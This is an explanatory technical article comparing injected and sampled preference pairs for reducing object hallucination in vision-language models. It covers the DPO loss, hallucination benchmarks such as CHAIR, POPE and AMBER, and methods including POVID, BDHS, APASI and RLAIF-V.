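# Injected versus sampled hallucination pairs in vision-language model preference training

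## What the two kinds of preference pair are and how hallucination is scored

Injected pairs and sampled pairs are two kinds of preference data that researchers use to reduce hallucination in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. A hallucination is a statement in that text that the image contradicts or does not support. Each preference pair contains two responses to the same image and prompt, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). For an injected pair, a person or another model makes the rejected response by putting errors into a better one. For a sampled pair, the model being trained generates both responses, and a verifier (a person, an object detector or another model) decides which fits the image better. The location of an injected error is known exactly,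 but the model might never have made that error itself, whereas sampling produces errors that the model does make and the verifier has to find.

### Why these models hallucinate

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts that a vision-language model typically has. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connection module translates those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, then join them using captioned images and fine-tune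 the result on instructions about images. The language model therefore learns strong associations between words without any images, before it is joined to the encoder.

Those habits already caused errors in older captioning systems. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give the example of a caption that mentioned a fork beside a plate of broccoli when the image contained no fork. A model given only the image predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while a model given only the preceding words predicted a fork. Among the systems they tested, those that hallucinated more also made errors that a pure language model would have predicted.

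Li and colleagues found the same pattern in four vision-language models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have labelled 80 kinds of object. Between 42 and 55 percent of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the collection. In photographs with a dining table, 56 to 66 percent of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found more co-occurrence in captions with hallucinations. For example, a model may add sky to a picture of grass alone because the two often appear together in training data. They also found that the model tended to give hallucinated objects a low probability, and that these objects cluster towards the end of a caption. They tentatively attribute the late errors to early mistakes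 and uncertainty, which accumulate because the model builds each sentence on the text before it.

In many of these cases the model has the right information about the image. *NoLan* (2026) reports that the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a widely used model, can detect with high accuracy whether an object is present in cases where the full model gets it wrong. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could read an object's presence from a model's internal states with more than 95 percent accuracy, even for objects that the experimenters had masked out of the picture. The bias was mostly in the output layer, which scored "TV" and "laptop" higher when the image contained a remote control. *HII-DPO* (2026) describes a related failure, in which the rest of the scene leads a model to report an object that someone has removed from the image. If the fault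 lies largely in what the model tends to write, training on preferences between texts is reasonable to try.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points to other causes, including noisy web captions and random cropping of training images, which can cut out an object that the caption still mentions. Not all hallucinations are about objects. When annotators corrected about 1,400 responses for that project, 41 percent of the corrected passages concerned objects, 20 percent positions, 17 percent numbers and 10 percent attributes such as colour.

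### The DPO loss

Most of the work on injected and sampled pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a training loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised for text-only models. With an image added to the input, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}$$

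where

- $m$ is the image and $x$ the prompt;
- $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one ("w" for win, "l" for lose);
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it;
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to response $y$;
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model;
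- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss holds the model near the reference model;
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The fraction in $s(y)$ measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. At the start it equals 1 for both responses, so both values of $s$ are 0, and the loss for every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as before (a logarithm of 2) and the rejected response one-twentieth as likely (a logarithm of −3). The gap between the logarithms is 5, which multiplied by $\beta$ gives 0.5. The logistic function of 0.5 is 0.62, so the loss has dropped to 0.47. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even while both responses become less likely, provided that the rejected one drops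 further.

A training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on this update shrinks as the gap between the two grows in favor of the chosen response. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in the example above, and close to 0 once the gap is wide.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When two responses open with the same words, training to raise the probability of one and lower that of the other cancels out on those words, so the model learns only from the first difference onward. The wording of a pair therefore matters as well as its truth. Yu and colleagues split the difference between two responses into the part people care about, superficial features that happen to go with it, and random variation in phrasing. Two independently written captions differ in all three ways, while a caption and a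 lightly edited copy differ mostly in the first.

### One image, three pairs

The table shows three preference pairs for a hypothetical photograph of a dog asleep on a grey couch. A remote control lies beside it, a book and a potted plant are in the background, and there is no television. An annotator captioned the photograph "A dog sleeps on a grey couch next to a remote control." One pair is injected, one is sampled, and one is corrected, which means that the rejected response is the model's own and the chosen response is an edited version of it.

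| | Injected pair | Sampled pair | Corrected pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | A dog sleeps on a grey couch next to a remote control. | A brown dog is resting on the sofa, and a remote is close by. | A dog is lying on a couch, with a remote near its paws. |
| Rejected response | A dog sleeps on a red couch next to a remote control and an umbrella. | A dog is lying on a couch in front of a television, with a remote near its paws. | A dog is lying on a couch in front of a television, with a remote near its paws. |
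| Who wrote the error | An outside editor | The model | The model |
| Who wrote the chosen text | The annotator | The model | The model, with an outside editor's changes |
| How likely the model was to write the chosen text | Varies; likely if the caption was in its training data | Likely | Less certain, because of the edit |
| How likely the model was to write the rejected text | Often unlikely | Likely | Likely |

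The last two rows concern on-policy and off-policy text. A response is on-policy if the model is likely to generate it before preference training, and off-policy if the model is unlikely to. Yang and colleagues define a response as on-policy when $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)$ exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$. Any particular long caption has a tiny probability, though, so in practice the distinction is a matter of degree. It also does not depend on who wrote the text. If the editor had inserted a television instead of an umbrella, the model would have been quite likely to make the same error on its own.

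Rafailov and colleagues' method produces a sampled pair, since both responses come from the reference model and people label them. They also allowed for existing datasets, which much of the work on images used. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn from a chosen response that is off-policy. Sampled pairs also have a weakness, because the verifier only has to rank the two responses. If both wrongly mention the television, the pair does not teach the model to avoid that error.

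Real pipelines mix these features. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, reviews several of the datasets. For one of them, VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked responses from a pool of 12 models, so the pairs look sampled, although most of the text comes from models other than the one being trained. POVID combines errors that GPT-4V injects with errors that the model being trained makes when random noise obscures the image. The Apple team's own method hides most of the image from the model and has it complete the second half of each sentence in a correct caption. The chosen text comes from a dataset, as in an injected pair, but the model itself writes the error.

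Sources can disagree about how to classify a method. Yang and colleagues count HA-DPO among the methods that correct a model's own responses, while Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, describes HA-DPO's rejected responses as containing inserted hallucinations. Checking who wrote the error and who wrote the chosen text in each dataset is safer than relying on the label.

### Measures that score free captions

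The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. A script picks out the words in a caption that name one of the 80 COCO object types, allowing for synonyms, and checks them against the annotators' labels and the human-written captions for the image. Two scores come out of this, and a third quantity, coverage (also called object recall), belongs beside them:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

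$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{objects in the image that the caption names}}{\text{all objects in the image}}$$

The caption "A dog is lying on a couch in front of a television, with a remote near its paws" mentions four objects. The television is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/4, or 25 percent, and CHAIRs counts the caption as one that contains a hallucination. The photograph contains five labelled objects (dog, couch, remote, book, potted plant) and the caption mentions three of them, so coverage is 60 percent. The caption "A dog" would score a perfect 0 on CHAIRi, but its coverage would be 20 percent.

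CHAIRi also counts repeated mentions, as Lee points out. Adding the sentence "The dog looks comfortable on the couch" to the longer caption lowers CHAIRi from 25 to 17 percent, although the caption still mentions the television and coverage has not changed. The prompt also affects the score. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA model for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its CHAIRs rose from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. CHAIR scores from different papers are comparable only if the prompts and length limits match.

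Object HalBench, in the version that Yu and colleagues use, applies the same idea to detailed descriptions and varies the request across eight prompts to make the result more stable. Its response-level rate corresponds to CHAIRs and its mention-level rate to CHAIRi. Amirloo and colleagues found both CHAIR and Object HalBench very noisy and gave examples of obvious hallucinations that the scripts missed. They reported coverage instead, arguing that a model can lower its CHAIR score by writing short, unhelpful answers. This concern has some support, since Lee found that four publicly released models name fewer of the objects present after preference training.

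AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, uses 1,004 images outside the usual training sets, and annotators listed every visible object in them, including background such as the floor. For free descriptions it has four scores, each an average over the images:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image;
- Cover, which is coverage;
- Hal, often written HalRate, the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object;
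- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of absent things which the annotators thought a model would be likely to imagine.

LLaVA-1.5 scored 7.8, 51.0, 36.4 and 4.2 percent on these. The scores can rank models differently. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5) but a higher Hal (30.7 against 23.6), probably because it named more of the objects present (a Cover of 67.1 against 49.4) and so had more chances to hallucinate at least once. AMBER and COCO numbers are not interchangeable. Lee measured a coverage of 80.5 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO images and 51.8 percent on AMBER, which uses different object lists.

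### POPE and MMHal-Bench

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the instability of CHAIR. It replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The rest concern absent objects, which are chosen differently in each of three versions: at random, from objects common in the dataset (popular), or from objects that often occur together with what is in the image (adversarial). *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the usual COCO setup, which has 500 images with six questions each per version, or 9,000 questions in total. The metrics are accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95 percent of the random questions and had an F1 of 69, even though its accuracy was 54 percent, close to the 50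 percent expected from guessing.

POPE takes its answers from the COCO labels, some of which are wrong. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models levelled off between 86 and 88 percent, regardless of their results on other tests. They checked 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found incorrect or disputable labels in as many as 20 percent of them, including disputes over whether a truck is a car. *RePOPE* (2025) later relabelled the same images. The errors were uneven across POPE's three versions, and correcting them changed the ranking of models. According to *SpecLook* (2026), the corrected versions keep 2,774, 2,727 and 2,684 of their original 3,000 questions. A difference of one or two points near the ceiling of the original POPE is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

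MMHal-Bench is smaller and more open. Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023). They wrote 96 questions of eight types, including counting, spatial relations and things that are not in the picture, and selected for questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. A text-only GPT-4 grades the answers, using a list of object categories and a human-written reference answer in place of the image. Sun and colleagues reported that its grades for two models agreed with human judgement in 94 percent of cases, but warned that short or evasive answers can score well.

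Yu and colleagues later concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from such incomplete notes, so they had people judge the answers. Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with 21 of GPT-4's 96 scores when they compared two models by hand. In one case, the reference answer said that there were four people in the image, and GPT-4 marked "a man, a woman, and two children" as a hallucination because the reference did not mention them. In another, it missed an invented side view of a backpack. Penalising correct detail puts models that describe more at a disadvantage, which is a problem when testing methods that may change how much a model describes. Amirloo and colleagues therefore created a variant, MMHALBench-V, in which GPT-4o grades the answers with access to the image.

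### The model behind most of the evidence

Most of the experiments on injected and sampled pairs use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 with about seven billion parameters. Many methods start from its weights, which makes their results easier to compare. But it is weak by current standards, and in 2024 Amirloo and colleagues had already moved to its successor, LLaVA 1.6-7B, because it had a much stronger baseline. Sampling produces fewer errors from a model that hallucinates less to begin with, and those errors may be of a different kind, so a ranking of methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B may not hold for newer models.

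## How hallucinations are injected into correct captions

Methods for making injected pairs differ mainly in who writes the false statements and how closely those statements resemble the trained model's own errors.

### Errors from an outside model

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced POVID, a two-stage method that uses GPT-4V in its first stage. They randomly drew 17,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of questions and answers about images that had already been used to train LLaVA. They kept the existing answers as the chosen responses because two sampled answers can both be wrong.

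For captions, GPT-4V received the image, the question and the existing answer. Its instructions were to write a confusing but false version with the same general meaning, using errors such as

- objects that often appear in such scenes but are absent from this one;
- wrong numbers of things, or wrong relations between them;
- wrong attributes, such as colour.

For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V put errors into the reasoning and changed the conclusion only if the errors led to a different one. A rejected answer can therefore reach the right conclusion for false reasons.

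One published example is a photograph of two men in a small boat. In the chosen caption, one man stands near the centre, the other sits and rows, the man in a headscarf watches a television on board, and there are a few other boats behind them. GPT-4V's version gives the men fishing poles, has the standing man sit and fish, and has both men watching the television. The fishing poles are a good choice because they suit a small boat and a reader can't tell from the text alone that they are false. But GPT-4V also left out the headscarf and reworded the ending, so training on this pair teaches the model to mention the headscarf and prefer one closing phrase to another, as well as to avoid the fishing poles.

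In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) replaced selected phrases in correct captions and left the rest of each sentence alone. Gemini Vision Pro, a Google model, wrote the correct captions for images from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images with detailed annotations. In the paper's example, a young man in a white shirt and blue jeans who is skateboarding in a skate park becomes a young woman in a black dress and red sneakers who is rollerblading in a roller rink. Some replacements came from a list of things that often occur together in a large image dataset, and others came from a language model. The researchers also reversed the answers to some yes/no questions, for a total of 21,500 pairs. They call their trained models HALVA.

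Because every false phrase lines up with a true one, the loss can compare phrases instead of whole captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

where

- $N$ is the number of replaced phrases;
- $P(c_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th correct phrase, after the preceding words of the correct caption;
- $P(h_i)$ is the probability that it gives to the false phrase, after the preceding words of the false caption.

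If the correct phrase has a probability of 0.3 and the false one 0.1, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. The fraction equals $\sigma(\log P(c_i)-\log P(h_i))$, so the loss has the same shape as DPO's but doesn't use a reference model. In DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however likely the false statement is. Here the starting weight is $P(h_i)/(P(c_i)+P(h_i))$, so an error that the model would hardly ever make has almost no effect on training. The weight is 0.25 in the example, but only 0.003 if the false phrase has a probability of 0.001.

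This loss also excludes the unchanged words. In DPO, shared words that come after the first difference between the captions still affect the loss, because the text before them differs.

Sarkar and colleagues add a second term to keep the model from drifting. This term rises when the model gives the words of a correct response less probability than a frozen copy does. With a weight of 0.01 on this term, the model moved far from its starting point, and they settled on 0.4 for the 7B model. That model scored 6.6 percent on AMBER's CHAIR, against 7.8 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its coverage was two points higher.

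### Errors from the trained model

GPT-4V and Gemini may introduce errors that LLaVA would never make. Alternatively, the model being trained can write the false text itself, with some or all of the image information removed.

POVID's second stage does this with noise. Zhou and colleagues blend the image $m$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$m_k=\sqrt{a_k}\,m+\sqrt{1-a_k}\,\epsilon$$

where $a_k$ shrinks as the number of noise steps $k$ grows. They use 500 steps. By the schedule that Amirloo and colleagues took from the published code, this works out at a weight of about 0.86 for the image and 0.50 for the noise. The aim is a level at which a person still recognises the picture but the model relies more on word associations. In one example, the image shows a knife and a plate, and the model has to continue a sentence that has just mentioned the knife. With moderate noise, "fork" became more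 likely than "plate", and with more noise the most likely word was "pixel".

Given the noised image and the correct caption up to each position, the model predicts the most likely next token. These predictions are joined to form the rejected response. For example, if the correct text is "a parking meter", the model might predict "stop" instead of "parking" as the second word. It still predicts the third word from the correct text, "a parking", so it chooses "meter", and the result is "a stop meter".

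Zhou and colleagues generate these tokens during training, so that the errors keep up with the model as it changes. The loss for this stage sets the chosen response against both rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_0\,s(y_w)-\beta_1\,s(y_1)-\beta_2\,s_k(y_2)\big)\Big]$$

where

- $y_1$ is GPT-4V's version and $y_2$ the token-by-token response;
- $s$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, and $s_k$ is the same quantity with the noised image as input;
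- $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are constants.

According to Amirloo and colleagues, the published code differs slightly by computing a separate DPO loss for each rejected response and averaging the two. Training makes three passes through the data with GPT-4V's text alone, then one with the combined loss. In Zhou and colleagues' own test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRs fell from 66.8 to 39.6 percent with GPT-4V's text alone and to 31.8 percent with both stages.

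When Amirloo and colleagues reproduced the noised-image stage, it often generated nonsense. One rejected response for a photograph of a parking meter contained "blalla meter". The model is already unlikely to write such text, so training it to make that text even less likely has little benefit. Amirloo and colleagues also found that no single noise level suited every image.

Their own method, bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), hides each of the visual encoder's vectors with a probability of 0.99 instead of blurring the image. The program cuts every sentence of a reference caption at a random point, and the model writes a new ending with the correct earlier sentences as context. If an answer begins with yes or no, the program swaps that word half of the time. A separate text model then measures how similar the new response is to the reference. If the similarity is above 0.97, the program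 tries again with a new mask and new cutting points. After four failed attempts, the model writes a response without the reference, and the program accepts that response regardless of its similarity.

Because the model writes several words in a row, each sentence is fluent, but the sentences may not fit together. In one example, the reference describes a bowl of oranges on a wooden table, with more oranges scattered around. The rejected response instead describes a neat pile of oranges on the table, a circle of oranges around the bowl, and a banana. Its second sentence refers to "the bowl" although the first no longer mentions one. This happens because the context for every sentence is the correct caption, which also prevents an error in one sentence from spreading to the next.

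The amount of masking affects how far-fetched the errors are. When no image vectors were masked, the model still described a parking meter. It replaced the parking meter with a mailbox when 98 percent were masked, a fire hydrant at 99 percent, and a person's face at 100 percent. Mailboxes and fire hydrants also stand beside streets, so the remaining one or two percent of vectors may still carry some information about the scene.

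In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate the errors from a different image instead of a damaged one. They blank out objects, attributes and relations in the chosen caption, find a similar photograph in the training set, and have a vision-language model fill in the blanks from that photograph. They accept the result if its similarity to the chosen caption is below 0.95. The errors should be plausible for the original scene because they describe a similar one.

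APASI, from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, takes the image away completely but supplies the object to hallucinate. It needs no reference captions. The chosen response is the model's own caption, including any errors it already contains, and the rejected response is the same caption with a further error. Lu and colleagues first had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe about 23,000 images and counted how often each pair of objects appeared in the same caption. For each caption, the program then

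1. picks a sentence to replace, giving sentence $k$ of $L$ the weight $1+(k-1)/L$ and exempting the first, so that in a five-sentence caption the second sentence has a 20 percent chance and the fifth a 30 percent chance;
2. picks an object that often appears alongside those in the remaining sentences but is not in the caption;
3. puts the object into one of 21 stock openings, such as "There is a table";
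4. has the model continue from this opening, with the prompt and the preceding sentences but no image;
5. puts the new sentence in place of the old one.

By default it replaces 20 percent of the sentences, which is one sentence in a caption of average length. One photograph shows a man holding a kite in a courtyard, and the model's caption adds that he seems to be enjoying his time outdoors. The rejected version replaces that remark with a sentence about a nearby table, possibly for holding the kite.

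Lu and colleagues based the design on LLaVA's errors. Of the objects it hallucinated, 68 percent were among the five objects that most often appear with one it had named correctly. Deleting the first sentence of each caption lowered CHAIRs only from 51.0 to 49.8 percent, while deleting the fifth lowered it to 37.0. *ADAPT* (Yao et al., 2026) also found that hallucination becomes markedly more likely late in a response.

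### What makes an injected error useful

Lu and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each version. The table shows the results in percent. Lower scores are better.

| Training data | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi | AMBER CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.0 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| Full APASI method | 38.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Random absent object instead of a likely one | 44.4 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
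| Single-word swaps instead of new sentences | 49.6 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| No guiding object | 66.7 | 21.0 | 11.3 |
| No extra weight on later sentences | 39.7 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Reference caption as the chosen response | 38.1 | 9.7 | 5.9 |

Using random objects removed about half of the improvement in CHAIRs. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because only the choice of object differs between the sentences. The model had less to learn from sentences about unlikely objects, even though they may be just as false.

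Single-word swaps had almost no benefit. In the caption for the kite photograph, they produced a man holding a car with long streamers, and "several other chair" in the scene. A model can detect such errors from the text alone. These swaps broke the grammar as well as the sense, so their failure doesn't show that short edits always fail. HALVA's edits are also short, but its false captions are coherent.

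Without the guiding object, training made the model much worse than it was before. With no image and no object to describe, the model may continue with a harmless sentence about something already in the caption. For the kite photograph, it wrote that the kite was flying high and attracting attention. Lu and colleagues count this as correct, although it seems to conflict with the photograph, in which a man is holding the kite. They argue that such pairs are invalid because the rejected response contains no added hallucination.

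That explains why the training did not help, but random mislabelling alone would not obviously raise the hallucination rate by 16 points. The rate probably rose because the labels were wrong in a consistent direction. The program more often replaced sentences late in the caption, where the model's own hallucinations cluster, and DPO treated the original sentences as better than their replacements. In many pairs, the model probably learned to prefer a sentence that introduced a new and possibly imaginary object over one that kept to what the caption had already mentioned.

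Giving later sentences extra weight made little difference. Using the reference caption from LLaVA's training data as the chosen response, instead of the model's own caption, also made little difference. The chosen caption can apparently contain errors, as long as the rejected one contains more. But LLaVA had already trained on those reference captions, so captions from elsewhere might not work as well.

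Changing the list of object names had as large an effect as choosing between random and likely objects. When Lu and colleagues used a newer list with more and finer categories to recognise objects in the captions, CHAIRs fell from 38.1 to 31.7 percent.

They also varied the injection rate, which is the share of sentences that the program replaces:

| Injection rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
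|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench CHAIRs | 49.2 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 41.3 | 46.4 |
| Object HalBench CHAIRi | 15.3 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 12.3 |

Lu and colleagues say results are weaker at high rates because a caption full of false sentences is too easy to tell from the original. They attribute the poor result at 0.1 to rounding. About half of the captions are so short that a tenth of their sentences rounds to zero, which leaves no usable pair.

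The loss of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Training on only 6,000 pairs at a rate of 0.2, about half as many as would remain, gave a CHAIRs of 46.0, which is better than 49.2. Both rates also mean replacing one sentence in a caption of six or seven. Some of the gap may be chance, and if so, differences of a few points elsewhere in these tests are uncertain too. The advantage of likely objects over random ones is more convincing because it appears on all three measures.

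Lu and colleagues got their best results by starting with easy pairs. They trained in three rounds with rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, making new pairs with the updated model each time, and CHAIRs fell to 31.7 percent. This order also beat the reverse order and two fixed rates on MM-Vet, a test of general ability.

Amirloo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about plausibility with GPT-4 as the editor. They instructed it to write errors that a reader could not spot without the image. Performance dropped when they used a less capable editor or added obvious giveaways, such as a remark that the response was factually incorrect. They gave no figures for this, but the effect of the giveaways makes sense because a model can lower the probability of such a remark without learning anything about the image.

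Subtler clues may have the same effect. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models, which score responses, to pick the chosen response in a pair. A reward model trained on POVID's GPT-4V pairs was right on 99 percent of held-out POVID pairs but only 24 percent of RLHF-V pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. A reward model trained on RLHF-V was right on 86 percent of RLHF-V pairs and 12 percent of POVID pairs.

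The edited response is the rejected one in POVID but the chosen one in RLHF-V, where annotators corrected a model's errors. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the reward models had learned to recognise unedited text rather than which response fitted the image. DPO is a different procedure, but a model trained with it could learn the same cue, and part of what it learned from injected pairs would then be about the editor's style.

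Having the model being trained write the errors itself avoids some of this problem. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) studied video captions and found that false captions from the model itself led to better object and action scores than false captions from GPT-4o. Its training loss was not plain DPO, so the advantage may be larger or smaller for the methods above.

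### When the injected error is true

An injected pair is certain to contain a known error only if the injected text is false and the original caption is correct. The methods differ in how they guard against injecting text that happens to be true.

| Method | Source of the chosen caption | Source of the error | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID, first stage | LLaVA-Instruct | GPT-4V | GPT-4V has the image and instructions to contradict it |
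| POVID, second stage | LLaVA-Instruct | Trained model | None beyond the noise |
| HALVA | Gemini, using the image and annotations | Co-occurrence list or language model | The new concept must be absent from the image |
| BDHS | Reference caption | Trained model | Text similarity of at most 0.97, except on the last attempt |
| Re-Align | A stronger vision-language model | A vision-language model with a similar image | Text similarity below 0.95 |
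| APASI | Trained model | Trained model | The object must be absent from the caption |

A text can differ from the reference and still be true. With 98 percent of a photograph of Big Ben hidden, one BDHS response described a clock tower with a blue sky background. That may well be accurate, only less specific. The pair would teach the model to name the landmark, which is a different skill from avoiding hallucination.

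APASI's safeguard is also weak because the program checks the new object against the caption, not the image. The earlier photograph of the dog on the couch has a book in the background. If the model's caption mentions only the dog, the couch and the remote, the program could pick the book, because books often appear in the same rooms as couches. The rejected response would then contain a true statement, and training would discourage the model from mentioning an object that is in the image. This risk increases with the number of objects the caption omits.

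GPT-4V can check its changes against the image, but it sometimes hallucinates too, as its AMBER scores show. POVID assumes that the LLaVA-Instruct answers it uses as chosen responses are correct. If one contains a hallucination that GPT-4V leaves unchanged, the hallucination appears in both responses, and training on the pair does little to make it less likely. If GPT-4V replaces the hallucination, it remains only in the chosen response, and DPO makes it more likely.

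Despite these risks, injection needs fairly few resources. POVID requires GPT-4V to rewrite 17,000 answers, and HALVA requires captions from Gemini, but neither needs human labels for its pairs. BDHS needs only the trained model, existing captions and a small text model for the similarity check, which about three-quarters of its responses pass at the first attempt. APASI needs no outside captions. On eight V100 GPUs, Lu and colleagues took 80 minutes to generate the original captions, 3 minutes to count the objects and 80 minutes to write the false sentences. Training took six hours.

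## How a model's own hallucinations are sampled and verified

The quality of sampled pairs depends heavily on the verifier that looks for the model's errors. Some methods check a whole caption before ranking it, while others check each sentence before the model writes the next one.

### Counting false claims in whole captions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, developed a way to rank captions without proprietary models such as GPT-4V or the human annotators that some of them had relied on for RLHF-V. To train LLaVA-1.5-7B, they use LLaVA-NeXT, a related open model with 34 billion parameters, as the verifier. Their procedure has six steps:

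1. The model writes several captions for the same image and prompt. Only the random seed differs, so the captions are similar in style and differ mostly in content.
2. A language model splits each caption into claims, which are short sentences that each state one fact. It leaves out opinions.
3. A language model turns each claim into a yes/no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
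4. The verifier receives the image and one question at a time. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", the program rejects the claim.
5. The program counts the rejected claims in each caption and pairs captions that have different counts. The caption with fewer rejected claims is the chosen response. If a prompt yields more than two pairs, the program keeps two at random.
6. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model writes the captions for the next round.

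Each of the four rounds uses 4,000 prompts. New captions are needed because the model's errors change as it trains, so pairs from the original model would gradually become off-policy.

The photograph shows the dog asleep on a couch, with no television in the room. The caption "A dog is lying on a couch in front of a television, with a remote near its paws" contains three claims. Suppose the verifier gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04 for the couch, 0.85 and 0.12 for the remote, and 0.30 and 0.65 for the television. The program rejects only the television claim, so the caption has a count of 1. This is caption A in the table, which also shows three other hypothetical captions of the same photograph.

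| Caption | Claims | Rejected claims | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 6 | 2 | 33% |

Four captions make six possible pairs. B and D have the same count, which leaves five. C is better than A, B and D, and A is better than B and D. The program keeps two of these five pairs. If one of them is A over B, the chosen caption contains the imaginary television.

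Ranking by the share of rejected claims would put B ahead of A. When Yu and colleagues tested this alternative, human checkers agreed with 83.3 percent of the pairs ranked by share and 96.7 percent of those ranked by count. After training, the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.1 percent with shares and 13.3 percent with counts. One problem with shares is that adding true claims to a caption lowers its share of false ones, even if every false claim remains.

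Counts have the opposite weakness, because a caption that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. To limit this bias, the program removes pairs whose chosen caption is too short, until the captions differ in length by less than one word on average. But two captions of equal length may still name different numbers of objects.

The next table shows what happened when Yu and colleagues changed the verifier, in percent.

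| Verifier | Human agreement with the pairs | Object HalBench response-level rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training (LLaVA-1.5-7B) | | 54.5 |
| 34B model, one claim at a time | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| 12B model, one claim at a time | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| 34B model, one score for the whole caption | 66.7 | 53.1 |

Without the split into claims, training had almost no effect. An agreement of 66.7 percent is also weaker than it looks, because a pair counted as correct if the chosen caption was at least as good as the rejected one. A random ranking would therefore score 50 percent plus half the percentage of ties. The sample may also have been small, since all of these agreement rates are multiples of 1/30. The large differences in the hallucination rate are better evidence that an open model can judge single claims much more reliably than whole captions.

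A model can check its own captions this way. When OmniLMM, a 12B model, both wrote and verified the captions, its response-level hallucination rate fell from 19.4 to 4.5 percent. This is plausible because each question presents one claim without the preceding sentences, so word associations influence the answer less. It would not work for a model like the original LLaVA, which answered "yes" to almost every POPE question and so would reject very few claims.

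All this checking takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues trained a small language model to split the captions and write the questions efficiently, but collecting the data for LLaVA-1.5-7B still took 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with six hours for training. For APASI, which injects errors, Lu and colleagues generated all their pairs in less than three hours on eight older GPUs.

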